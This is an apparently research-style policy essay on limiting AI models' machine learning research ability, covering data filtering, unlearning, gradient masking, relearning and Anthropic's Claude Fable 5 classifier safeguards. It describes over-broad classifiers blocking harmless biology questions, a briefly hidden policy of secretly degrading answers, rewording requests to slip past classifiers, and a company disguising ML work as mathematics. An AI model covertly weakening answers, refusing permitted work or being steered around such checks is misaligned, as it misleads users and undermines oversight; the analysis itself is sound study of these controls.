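The full texts contain roughly three to five times as many cases as the abstracts. Castro-Torres and colleagues doubt that the true level is as high as the figures in the last column, because *PLOS ONE* favours quantitative work and they didn't check how often the full-text search was wrong. Computer science, at 23.5%, also raises the figures in the first row. Neuroscience reached 10%, while chemistry and materials science were the lowest in the physical sciences.

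Definitions matter just as much. Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski (2026), in *From inference to prediction*, counted any paper since 1990 whose title or abstract named one of 255 techniques, including linear regression, which long predates AI. By that count, the share was 5% in neuroscience and 3% in medicine. At the high end, *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse* (2026) reports deep learning in 67% of natural science papers (4,656 of 6,956), but its sample had already been narrowed to papers likely to use deep learning. The growth is less disputed. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) cites a count of about 80,000 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, over a quarter more than in 2024.

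None of these figures distinguishes using a tool like AlphaFold from building one. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) comes closest, sorting nearly 700,000 papers that use AI into those that apply an existing model, those that adapt one to a problem in their field, and those that develop new AI methods. Half applied a model, about 41% adapted one and 9% developed new methods. These papers come from all fields, including computer science, so the share that develops new methods is probably lower in biology. If the same split held in the life sciences, about 2% of papers there in 2024 would have adapted or developed AI, judging by abstracts, or several times that judging by full texts.

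It is also hard to distinguish using machine learning from developing it. Castro-Torres and colleagues note that in problem-oriented research, how to build the application is often the research question.

The numbers are smaller for foundation models, which developers train once at great expense so that others can reuse them for many tasks. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues found in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025) that 1.1% of all scientific papers in 2024 used one unchanged, and 0.3% customised one by training it further. That smaller share still represents a lot of work, as they estimate that 20,700 papers customised a model in 2023. Customising grew by 28% a year in biology and 68% in chemistry, though the chemistry figure lacks their usual correction for false positives.

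### Which of this work could help general AI?

Most of this work would not advance general AI. A biologist who wants to predict the stability of a few thousand proteins can use a standard software library and train her network on a laptop. An AI company would learn nothing from her project, because her methods are all years old and her data cover only her proteins. Much of scientific machine learning is closer to her project than to AlphaFold. Trišović and colleagues found that about two-fifths of the foundation models that scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than 100 million parameters (adjustable numbers), and almost three-quarters had fewer than a billion, whereas almost three-quarters of the models built that year had more than a billion.

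Designing a new architecture for proteins is more likely to help general AI, but the gains would be occasional and hard to foresee. AlphaFold's rule about triangles has no obvious use in a language model, because words in a sentence don't have distances that must fit together in space. Training a network on its own confident predictions would work in many fields, but machine learning researchers already knew that technique.

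Training a very large biological model is nearly the same job as training a language model. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute, Nvidia and partners released in 2025, learned to predict the next letter of DNA much as a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. It has up to 40 billion parameters, and training it took more than 2,000 Nvidia chips. The team needed the same distributed training skills as engineers who train large language models. Evo 2's training code and the engineers' experience could help improve a chatbot, though the finished model can't.

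Science does not always gain most from large models. On ERA's genomics problem, Aygün and colleagues excluded six foundation models of cells because the models did so badly. Only one of the six did better than leaving the differences between laboratories uncorrected.

### Methods that crossed over

The U-Net began in biology and later spread to general AI. Olaf Ronneberger, Philipp Fischer and Thomas Brox at the University of Freiburg published it in 2015 for outlining cells in microscope images. Biologists have few images with hand-drawn outlines, and one task came with only 30. The network shrinks the image step by step to identify what is in it, then enlarges it to locate those things. Direct links carry fine detail from the shrinking steps to the enlarging steps.

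In 2020, Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel used a U-Net in an image generator that starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues had taken the idea of generating this way from the physics of heat in 2015. Stable Diffusion, one of the first widely used generators, was also built around a U-Net. By 2025, U-Nets were back in science. *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI-powered Empirical Research Assistance* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2025) reports that two of ERA's three best programs for satellite images used U-Nets or a closely related network.

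Methods also move from machine learning into other sciences. Google researchers designed the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, for translation in 2017. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, uses an adapted form of the transformer's central mechanism, attention.

The U-Net took five years to move from biology into general AI, though, and it was used in image generators rather than language models. Many newer image generators have replaced it with a transformer. The limited evidence suggests that other fields usually borrow more from general AI than it borrows from them. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that papers using AI cite computer science more than other papers do, but don't cite other fields more. *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem* (2022) scored authors by how much they publish in AI journals. The scores clustered at the two extremes,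 never and always, and the AI specialists collaborated mostly with each other. Neither study counted how often AI researchers borrow from biology, which would be the direct test.

### Progress through the spared fields

A limit that spared every other science would leave open some indirect routes to better AI. Mathematics is the quickest, because a proof or a formula can become working code within days. In 2022, Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor searched for ways to multiply matrices and found some that ran 10 to 20% faster on particular chips. Hao and colleagues cite this as work that can "recursively accelerate deep learning itself". Statistics is nearly as quick, since a better way to choose training data or interpret a small experiment applies directly to large models.

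The recorded gains are small. AlphaEvolve, for example, cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Suppose the hypothetical company with 12-month generations got ten such savings in every generation, and training time were its only constraint. Its speed-up per generation, k, would be about 1.1, and an endless series of ever-shorter generations would take about eleven years in total, compared with three years at k = 1.5. An unusually good theorem could change that, but nobody can plan when one will be found.

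Better chips from physics and materials science could eventually matter more, but they take years to arrive. Agrawal and colleagues name computing and energy as bottlenecks in making larger models, so cheaper electricity would help AI. It would also benefit everyone else, and barring AI from solar panel research to slow AI down would restrict one of the sciences the limits are meant to spare.

All this describes how the channel works now. If machine learning research were off limits, a company would have a reason to have its AI work on matrix problems and call the work mathematics.

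### Where to draw the line

One proposal would limit work on general-purpose models but not on specialised ones such as AlphaFold, GraphCast and the biologist's small network. If a chemist trained an open language model further to extract reaction yields from 5,000 old laboratory notebooks, the limit would stop her because she was modifying a general-purpose model, even though her aim was to make it better at reading notebooks. The 20,700 papers from 2023 must include many projects like hers.

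The scale of computing is easier to measure. A limit might cover only training runs above some number of calculations, which would exempt almost all scientific machine learning except very large models like Evo 2. But it would also exempt much of the work it was meant to stop, because most new ideas are first tested on small models. For example, an engineer might want to know whether a language model can do without the third of its training text that nearly repeats the rest. He can test this on small models that need less computing than a weather model does, and if it works, his company saves a lot of money on its next large run.

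The remaining test is purpose, which Anthropic uses in its promise about its newest models. It classifies the chemist and the engineer correctly, because she wants yields and he wants a better language model. It fails with a mathematician who asks for a way to multiply large matrices in fewer steps, a problem her field has studied since Strassen's discovery in 1969. She has no interest in AI, so she would pass the test, but if her method proves fast on real chips, every AI company can use it as soon as she publishes.

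## Can a model be made poor at machine learning research and stay good at other sciences?

A limit on ability avoids the question of purpose, because the developer removes one ability from the model and keeps the others. Researchers have tried this on fairly small models, with targets such as medicine, dangerous biology and Python programming. They keep related material out of the training data, remove the ability from a finished model, or make the model store the ability in parts of the network that they can delete later.

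### Leaving it out of the training data

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, in a large collection of text. Its error is high when it gave the actual next token a low probability, and training adjusts the parameters to lower the average error. Data filtering removes text on the unwanted subject, so the model isn't trained to predict it.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered knowledge related to biological weapons out of training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They collected key terms from 24,453 documents on risky biology and flagged every training document that contained at least two. Their strong filter dropped all flagged documents, 8.42% of the main training collection. A weaker filter, which they used only in the last stage of training, sent flagged documents to a classifier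 that let the harmless ones back in. On test questions that came without a list of answers to compare, the filtered models did no better than chance.

O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in subjects unrelated to biology. Harmless biology is harder to spare, because the filter couldn't easily distinguish it from the dangerous kind. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that when the classifier caught 98% of the dangerous documents, only 44% of what it flagged was dangerous. The other 56% was harmless material that most biologists would want their model trained on.

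Filtering single tokens does less damage than filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried both methods to remove medicine from a model's training data while keeping biology. They used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into recognisable features, and found 600 features related to medicine. If a token strongly activated at least two of these, they labelled it medical, along with any neighbours that activated at least one. They used these labels to train a small classifier that looks at the words on both sides of a token, since "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. The classifier then marked the medical tokens throughout the training data. During training, the model either learned nothing from a marked token or saw a blank in its place.

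Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered models did about as well as guessing on two medical exams. To predict medical text as well as the largest model trained with blanked-out tokens, an unfiltered model would need only about 1/7,000 of the computing used to train that model. When whole documents were dropped instead, the fraction was about 1/30, so that method removed much less medical ability. Biology scores fell a little. The paper calls this drop slight in one place and not noticeable in another. Physics, mathematics and the humanities were unaffected. Stricter filtering removed more medical ability but made the models worse at everything.

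### Removing it after training

Data filtering means training a new model, which is very expensive. Unlearning starts from a finished one and trains it further to make

L(θ) = L_forget(θ) + λ · L_keep(θ)

as small as possible, where θ stands for the model's parameters. In the simplest version, L_forget is the model's error on the unwanted subject with a minus sign in front, so making it smaller pushes the error up. L_keep is the ordinary error on examples of what should survive, and λ sets how much the developer cares about those. Suppose one change to the parameters would raise the error on machine learning text by 2 and the error on biology text by 0.1. With λ = 10, L falls by 2 − 10 × 0.1 = 1, and training makes the change. With λ = 30, L rises by 1, and training avoids it.

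The second term protects only what its examples cover. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) used six unlearning methods to make a model with 3 billion parameters forget the 1986 Challenger disaster. Beforehand, the model correctly answered 44% of their questions about the space shuttle Challenger that had nothing to do with the accident, such as the year of its first flight. Afterwards, it answered none of them correctly under four of the methods, and 12% and 16% under the other two. One of the resulting models could no longer say which letter is the first to appear twice in the word "Challenger".

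When Peleg and colleagues added questions about closely related topics, and questions that looked or sounded like the forbidden ones, to the examples of what to keep, five of the six methods preserved more of that material. The weakest method had cut the average score on it from 51% to 24%, but with the added questions the score was 45%. These experiments concerned facts, but a developer who wanted to remove machine learning research ability would face the same problem. Ordinary biology text in L_keep would do little to preserve the model's ability to help a biologist train a small network, so the developer would have to include many examples of that kind of work.

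In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the ability to write Python from models with 14 million, 135 million and about 1 billion parameters. They first trained a copy of the model to be good at Python, because parameters that have only been deactivated are hard to find until they are reactivated. They used the copy to calculate which way to move each parameter to make the model worse at Python. They also calculated which way to move it to make the model better at Wikipedia text, the material to keep. They changed only the parameters for which the two directions agreed. By their measure, this worked 40% better than the previous best method, even after the model was retrained on Python.

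The experiment can't show how much else the models lost. Sondej and colleagues discarded every run in which the error on Wikipedia text rose by more than 0.05, so the remaining runs were bound to show a small loss. Wikipedia text is also very different from Python code. If they had tried to remove Python and keep Java, the two directions would presumably have agreed for fewer parameters, and the researchers would have had to either remove less Python or do more damage.

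### Confining it to parts that can be deleted

With gradient routing, the developer decides before training where the unwanted knowledge will go. Training calculates a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each parameter, and gradient routing blocks some of those adjustments depending on the text. Shilov and colleagues use a version called selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. When the model trains on text labelled as that subject, only the reserved part changes. When it trains on text known to be about other subjects, the reserved part is switched off, so that the rest of the network is trained to work without it. Text with no clear label trains the whole network as usual. After training, the developer sets the reserved part to zero.

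The method is meant to cope with bad labels. Once the reserved part of the network has started to specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly changes that part too. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from fewer than a million tokens. The share that leaked into the rest of the network was smaller in larger models.

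They then trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and removed biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They checked three neighbouring subjects for damage: medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without the articles on any of the four subjects.

Removing only the biology articles made the model worse at medicine and chemistry, although it had read every article on them, evidently because biology articles teach some of both. The masked model's error on those two subjects was between those of the two filtered models, but its error on biology was higher than either's. So for a given amount of damage to medicine and chemistry, masking removed more biology than filtering did. Masking also slightly reduced general knowledge, by about as much as training with 5 or 6% less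 computing would. However, these results only measure errors in predicting text. A model this small can't do research in any subject, so nobody knows whether a chemist would notice the difference.

Another design aims to make knowledge removable by separating what a model learns from each source. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model built this way averaged 56.0% on four general tests, against 55.5% for a standard model of the same size. This comparison reveals little because the tests are too hard for both models. On Winogrande, for example, guessing gives 50%, and the two models scored 53% and 51%.

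### What happens when the target is a skill

The closest experiment to removing a research skill concerns coding. In *Structurally Different, Functionally Persistent*, Kum, Kim and colleagues (2026) took three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and estimated how much each parameter matters for predicting code and for predicting Wikipedia articles. They set to zero the 0.5% of parameters that matter most for code, except any that were also in the top 0.5% for Wikipedia. As a control, they zeroed an equal number of other parameters of similar size in the same parts of the network. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved in a test of Python programming and a test of school mathematics.

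| Model | Python, before | Python, after | Mathematics, before | Mathematics, after | Mathematics, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 62.8 | 0 | 81.5 | 18.0 | 74.5 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 38.4 | 0 | 54.0 | 32.0 | 39.0 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 48.8 | 0 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 63.5 |

All three models stopped solving Python problems, although Kum and colleagues chose which parameters to remove using ten other programming languages. Coding seems to be a skill shared across languages, which makes it easy to remove as a whole. But the largest model also lost more than three-quarters of its ability at school mathematics, and comparison with the control shows that most of that loss came from removing the coding parameters in particular. Its score on a common-sense test fell from 78.6% to 68.4%. The other two models lost less mathematical ability, and in Mistral the control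 accounted for most of the loss.

A more careful method might have done less damage. Kum and colleagues protected the parameters that matter for Wikipedia but not those that matter for mathematics, and they didn't train the model afterwards to repair the damage. They were testing whether the same parameters still carry the coding skill after developers compress or adapt a model (they mostly do), so they had no reason to look for the least damaging way to remove that skill.

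Removing a broader skill seems to do more damage to a model's other abilities. *SCALPEL* (2026) removed 24 language skills, one at a time, from a model with about 1 billion parameters. Removing translation lowered the model's translation score from 82.5% to 57.5% but did not reduce its overall ability, which went from 0.497 to 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the general skill of generating language lowered the score on that skill by a similar amount, from 100% to 77.8%, but overall ability fell to 0.415 and the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

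Some people expect that developers can remove skills from a model as easily as facts. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model needs information to use most skills. For example, writing Python requires knowing the syntax and the usual patterns for functions that call themselves, and a developer could remove both. A comment on the essay replies that models may store skills differently from isolated facts, so unlearning might work differently on skills. The essay also warns that it may be very hard to filter enough information out of a large model's training data without hurting its performance on related tasks.

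### Does any of this carry over to machine learning research?

A brief search of research papers and the web found no attempt to remove machine learning research ability from a capable model. The best available evidence is the experiments on medicine, biology and coding, and there are several reasons to be careful with them.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge that a model learns from a small share of its documents. They contrast this with general tendencies, such as producing toxic text, which filtering has failed to remove reliably. Some of the knowledge used in machine learning research is precise and rare in this way. Few documents explain how to keep a training run going across thousands of chips, or which gains on small models have held up in large ones, and a developer could filter them out without the model losing much else. But models learn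 the skills that machine learning shares with biology from papers and code in every field, so no filter could remove those skills for machine learning alone.

The subjects in these experiments are also easier to recognise than machine learning. Medical text contains drug names, symptoms and doses, but a biologist's paper on predicting protein stability and an engineer's paper on training a language model both discuss learning rates, test sets and overfitting, often in the same words. A token filter aimed at machine learning could blank out much of the methods section in a biology paper and leave the introduction and results. The model would then read about thousands of such projects without learning how anyone carried them out.

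The developer would therefore have to choose a narrow target or a broad one. A narrow target would cover only knowledge about training very large models. It would hardly affect the biologist, but it would also do little to hinder an engineer who wanted to test on small models whether the near-duplicate text can be removed. A broad target would cover building and training any network. It would hinder the engineer at every step, but the biologist would also lose her stability predictor.

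These results also may not hold for larger models, since the largest model in any of these experiments had 8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew. But they warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might pick up a skill from the few examples that a filter misses or from a handful of examples in a prompt. They also call filtering "a blunt instrument", because their classifier finds text about a subject, which isn't always the text that makes a model good at it.

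These experiments all filtered the text used in a model's main training. Frontier models are then also trained on exercises, such as repairing software or running small experiments. Leaving out the machine learning exercises would probably be the easiest way to limit research ability, since it doesn't require a classifier or deleting any text. But a model trained on ordinary software engineering and statistics exercises might still be quite good at machine learning research.

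### Could the model learn it again?

A limit on ability may also not last. A model that can do research in physics can read a difficult paper, work out the method, write the code and check the result against theory. Machine learning papers are no harder than physics papers, and most of them are public. So a model that can learn new physics from papers could presumably learn machine learning the same way, either by reading papers as it works or through further training. If the developer removed its general ability to learn from papers, the model would no longer be much use to physicists.

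Several experiments support this argument. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each question, and the models then did well on the subjects that the filter had kept from them. Filtering limits what a model remembers but does little to stop it from using information it is given.

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, used unlearning to suppress one classic algorithm at a time, 20 in all, in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and tested whether the models could rediscover it. They set programming problems that only the missing algorithm, or something equally fast, would solve in time. The models could run code and got comments on their failed attempts. Nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any model without hints, including Strassen's method for multiplying matrices,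 the ancestor of the one that AlphaEvolve improved on.

Two of the three models were "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. When given a hint that explained the algorithm step by step in plain language, both of them recovered every algorithm at least once. The larger one solved 88% of its attempts at Strassen's method, up from none. A general hint about the approach helped much less, and didn't help at all on Strassen's method. The models had evidently kept the skill of turning a description into working code, which research engineers use to implement papers.

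Researchers have found that further training also brings abilities back under every method, though at very different speeds. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, a model that had unlearned biology regained it with about a seventh of the training that the masked model needed, while the strictly filtered model needed as much as the masked one. Unlearning seems mostly to hide an ability, while filtering and masking prevent the model from acquiring most of it.

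An AI company could restore its model's machine learning ability more easily than an outsider could restore dangerous biology. O'Brien and colleagues hope that an outsider would struggle to find good training text for biology, since the set of documents and test questions they used had cost over $200,000 to make. An AI company already has the machine learning papers, its own code and the records of its earlier training runs, and $200,000 isn't much money for it. The company might not even need to restore anything. Shilov and colleagues point out that their method produces two models from a single training run, one with the reserved part and one without, and suggest that trusted users could have the fuller version. Rathi and Radford make a similar suggestion for filtered models. That is a sensible arrangement for dangerous biology. But for machine learning research, the obvious trusted users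 are the company's own researchers, whose work the limit is supposed to slow. So the limit would hold only if the company agreed not to keep the fuller model.

Supporters of a limit can reply that it can be useful even if it doesn't last, because a model that has to look everything up works more slowly than one that already knows it. If the limit cut the invented company's speed-up per generation from 1.5 to 1.2, its endless series of generations would take 12 × 1.2 / 0.2 = 72 months instead of 36. The company would get through the same generations, but the people who check its models would have twice as long.

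Some knowledge also never gets into papers, such as the ideas that failed and the experienced engineer's sense of what will scale. Zhao and colleagues' results give this reply some support. Their models needed something close to a recipe to recover the harder algorithms, and even with one, the larger thinking model succeeded in only 13% of its attempts at Hierholzer's algorithm. Published papers often give less detail than that. But the study used models of up to 12 billion parameters, far weaker than frontier models, and a stronger model may need fewer hints. The company's private records could also supply much of what the papers leave out.

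### An experiment that would settle it

To find out, a developer could train four versions of one capable model that differ only in what is removed from the training data. One version would get the normal data. A second would lose the narrow target, which is the papers, code and exercises on training very large models. A third would lose the broad target, which includes everything about building and training networks of any size. A fourth would lose an equal amount of technical text on an unrelated subject, such as databases. Removing any good text makes a model a little worse, just as zeroing Kum and colleagues' control parameters did, so the limited versions should be compared with the fourth version rather than the normal one.

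The researchers would then give every version of the model real machine learning projects. A version might have to find out whether the near-duplicate text can be removed, speed up a kernel, and predict which of ten small gains will also appear in a larger model. The projects in other sciences should lie at different distances from machine learning, as Peleg and colleagues' questions lay at different distances from the Challenger disaster. Planning the laboratory work for the virus-binding protein would be the farthest. Calculating the forces in a molecule with quantum mechanics would be closer, since it needs heavy computing but no learning from data. The biologist's stability predictor would be the closest. Wherever possible, the score should depend on the outcome, such as whether the protein binds, because multiple-choice questions would mostly test memory.

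The researchers could use Rathi and Radford's measure to compare such different projects. If a limited model does as well in a subject as a normal model trained with 1/s as much computing, its slowdown in that subject is s. The researchers would need smaller normal models to calculate this. A slowdown of 100 in machine learning research and 1.1 in biology would mean that the limit works and does little harm to biology. Slowdowns of 100 and 50 would mean that the model is much worse at both.

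Researchers would have to repeat every machine learning project under easier conditions, once with a library of papers for the model to consult and once after a fixed amount of further training on those papers. They should choose the library and the amount of training in advance, and give the normal model the same help. They could also test more strictly for rediscovery. *Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes removing a known result and all the knowledge that directly supports it, then asking the model to derive the result from what remains. Using this test on an established training technique would show whether a model that is good at physics and mathematics can work out machine learning on its own.

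If the narrow version were far behind the control in machine learning, even with the papers, but matched it on every other project, then a limit on ability could spare the other sciences. If only the broad version fell behind, and the stability predictor was the only other project on which it did worse, the limit would sacrifice scientific machine learning, and the share of papers that depend on it would give some idea of the loss. If the broad version also did worse on the quantum calculation and the laboratory plan, the fields would share too much for this kind of limit to work. If the limited versions caught up as soon as they had the papers, the limit would only cause a delay as long as the time it takes to read them.

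Training models on filtered data to test this would be expensive, because a loss of research ability only shows in models that would otherwise be good enough to do research. Rathi and Radford found that models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters were too weak even for their multiple-choice tests. A cheaper start would be to take an open model that can already complete some research projects, unlearn machine learning research from it, and run the same comparison. If the model stayed good at chemistry and biology, that would be a good reason to pay for a filtered version. If it didn't, filtering might still work, since unlearning is the rougher method, but someone would have to train the filtered model to find out.

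## Can a capable model refuse machine learning research and still help other scientists?

Limiting a model's replies leaves the model itself unchanged. The main public test of this approach is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. It has the same parameters as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small number of vetted partners, but it has extra safeguards, mostly safety classifiers. One of these safeguards targets a kind of machine learning research.

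### What Anthropic restricted

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the two models' abilities and risks, lists four areas for the new safeguards: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers), and "frontier LLM development", where LLM stands for large language model. Its examples of the last area are building the pipelines that feed text into a model's main training, building the infrastructure for distributed training, and designing chips for machine learning. These are specialized tasks that few scientists in other fields do. Anthropic expected no effect on the vast majority of AI development or research.

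Anthropic gave two reasons. It worried about speeding up other developers who might build systems as risky as its own without matching safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. It also noted that its terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models. A classifier also restrains customers who ignore those terms.

### The hidden version

According to the system card Anthropic published on 9 June, Fable 5 would give worse answers to requests about frontier LLM development without the user knowing. The system would pass requests touching on cybersecurity, biology or distillation to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tell the user. Anthropic replaced this passage two days later, but Willison (2026) preserved the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*.

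Anthropic named three ways to weaken the answers. The system could change the prompt before the model read it. It could use steering vectors, which are numbers added to the model's internal activity to push its answers in a chosen direction. Or it could use parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of extra parameters to alter the model's behaviour. Anthropic estimated that these measures would affect about 0.03% of traffic, most of it from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

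Hiding the limit makes it harder to get around. An engineer who is told that a classifier blocked his request can reword it and try again. If the classifier has a 90% chance of catching each version, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 versions gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the system instead gives him a slightly worse answer without telling him, he has no clear sign of which attempts failed.

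An honest user has the same difficulty. Suppose a physicist asks for help running a simulation across many machines, and the classifier mistakes her code for language model training. She gets a poor method, finds it slow and concludes that the idea doesn't work. If she knew the system had weakened its answer, she could reword her request, use another model or complain. Anthropic would also miss complaints that could help it correct the classifier.

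### The objections and the reversal

The reaction was immediate and mostly hostile. Goldman (2026) collected the main objections in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called the policy appalling and Anthropic "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour.

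Lambert objected most to the secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he accepted Anthropic's right to use its openly announced filters for cybersecurity and biology, though they frustrated him. He asked why requests about AI research didn't get a visible classifier too. Without one, he couldn't trust the model in his own work.

Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, raised the objection most relevant to other sciences. He imagined the model turning away a cancer researcher, then telling an Alzheimer's researcher that it was "becoming a bit dumb" about the AI part of the project. He thinks concentrating such abilities in one company slows science and technology.

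Neyshabur's point was probably too strong as a description of what Anthropic had announced. A typical machine learning project on Alzheimer's disease might train a network on a few thousand brain scans to recognise early signs. A scientist can do that on one machine, and it has little in common with building a distributed training system. The point applies better to the few groups that train very large scientific models, such as the team behind the DNA model Evo 2. It was also a fair point while the limit was secret, because a researcher on Alzheimer's disease could not check whether the limit applied to her.

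Safety researchers had a related complaint. Some of them study how a model picks up bad habits during its main training, which requires building or changing a training pipeline. Others look inside trained models or change how they learn to follow instructions. Their code can look the same as that of someone who wants a stronger model, so a classifier that checks the code may not be able to tell them apart. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, critics also feared for academics who test models or do AI research in the public interest. If the limit slowed research on controlling AI as much as research on improving it, it would waste some of the time that supporters of a slowdown want to gain.

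Late on 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would openly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. A spokesperson apologised, told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff", and warned that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. Lambert welcomed the quick change but wrote that it didn't fully restore his trust.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic has legitimate reasons not to want others to build frontier models with Fable, even if some of those reasons are commercial. He thought the serious mistake was hiding the limit. Most of the critics' arguments about trust no longer applied once the fallback was visible, but their arguments about power and the blurred border with safety research did not depend on secrecy.

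### Anthropic's own researchers

Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier would advance and the imbalance of power would grow. The system card supports his point about Anthropic's own use. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release, and the card gives examples of their work.

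Whether the exemption makes sense depends on what the limit is for. If the danger comes from developers with weaker safeguards, the reason Anthropic stressed, the company can consistently deny them help while using the model itself. But in the card, Anthropic also expresses concern about the overall pace of AI development, and a limit on outsiders doesn't slow development inside the company. Recursive self-improvement is likely to be fastest at a leading laboratory, which has the newest model, the training code and the chips in one place.

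In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, and it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR's later estimate for the growth of benchmark scores since October 2025, 1.9 times, is not far below a doubling. The Fable 5 safeguards would not have slowed Anthropic's own research, and the 14-day wait for new models came only in November.

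### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the current limits on Fable 5 and its September successor, Fable 5.1. The restricted LLM development tasks are a narrow set that includes distributed training infrastructure, machine learning chip design, and kernels for certain non-standard chips. When a request falls in this set, the ordinary Claude apps switch the conversation to an Opus model and show a notice. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Companies that connect their own software to Claude get a refusal with a stated reason unless they have set up a fallback.

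The classifier checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. So a chemist who asks about reaction yields could be moved from Fable 5 to Opus because a colleague's distributed training code is in the same folder. The conversation then stays on Opus, and if she switches back, the same material may trigger another block.

The kernel category could also restrict other scientists. A physicist might want Fable to write kernels for a supercomputer, as Oak Ridge does with AlphaEvolve. Anthropic's wording probably allows most such work, since common chips are not on the list, but scientists who compute on unusual hardware come close to what it restricts.

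A fallback hurts the user much less than a refusal because Opus can still answer, and the user loses only the difference between the two models on that task. For a routine question about a training script, the difference may be too small to notice. It is likely to be largest in long, difficult projects, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's lead over the company's other models grows with the length and complexity of the task. A scientist would therefore notice a false positive most in the kind of work she chose Fable for.

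### Why biology was hit harder

Biologists lost far more help than machine learning researchers did, although nobody was trying to slow biology down. At launch, Fable 5 sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. The day after its release, even the question "What is protein?" triggered this fallback, according to Understanding AI. Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions triggered any safeguard on average, while the limit on LLM development was expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The gap is wide, even though sessions and traffic are different units and the 5% includes cybersecurity.

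The reason was the risk of chemical and biological weapons, for which Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it can replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as past the first threshold. It judged that the model fell short of the second, but found this much less clear than for earlier models and thought the model could probably speed up expert teams.

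Harmful and useful biology are hard to separate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to protect against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. Someone with bad intentions can present a dangerous task as ordinary research like this.

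Anthropic therefore built in a safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. According to Anthropic, the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. Biologists lost some harmless uses of the model so that other users could have it sooner.

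Anthropic improved the classifier over the summer. The classifier's behaviour depends on written rules about what to block and what to allow, which Anthropic calls a constitution. Anthropic rewrote these rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples produced from the rules. It then checked that the classifier still blocked dangerous requests. In the company's tests, the version announced on 7 August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%.

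Most of the gain went to students, doctors with clinical questions, and people with everyday health questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic continued to advise against using Fable for professional biology research and drug development. The biologist who wants a protein that sticks to a virus would almost certainly get the weaker model, because her request involves both virology and molecular design.

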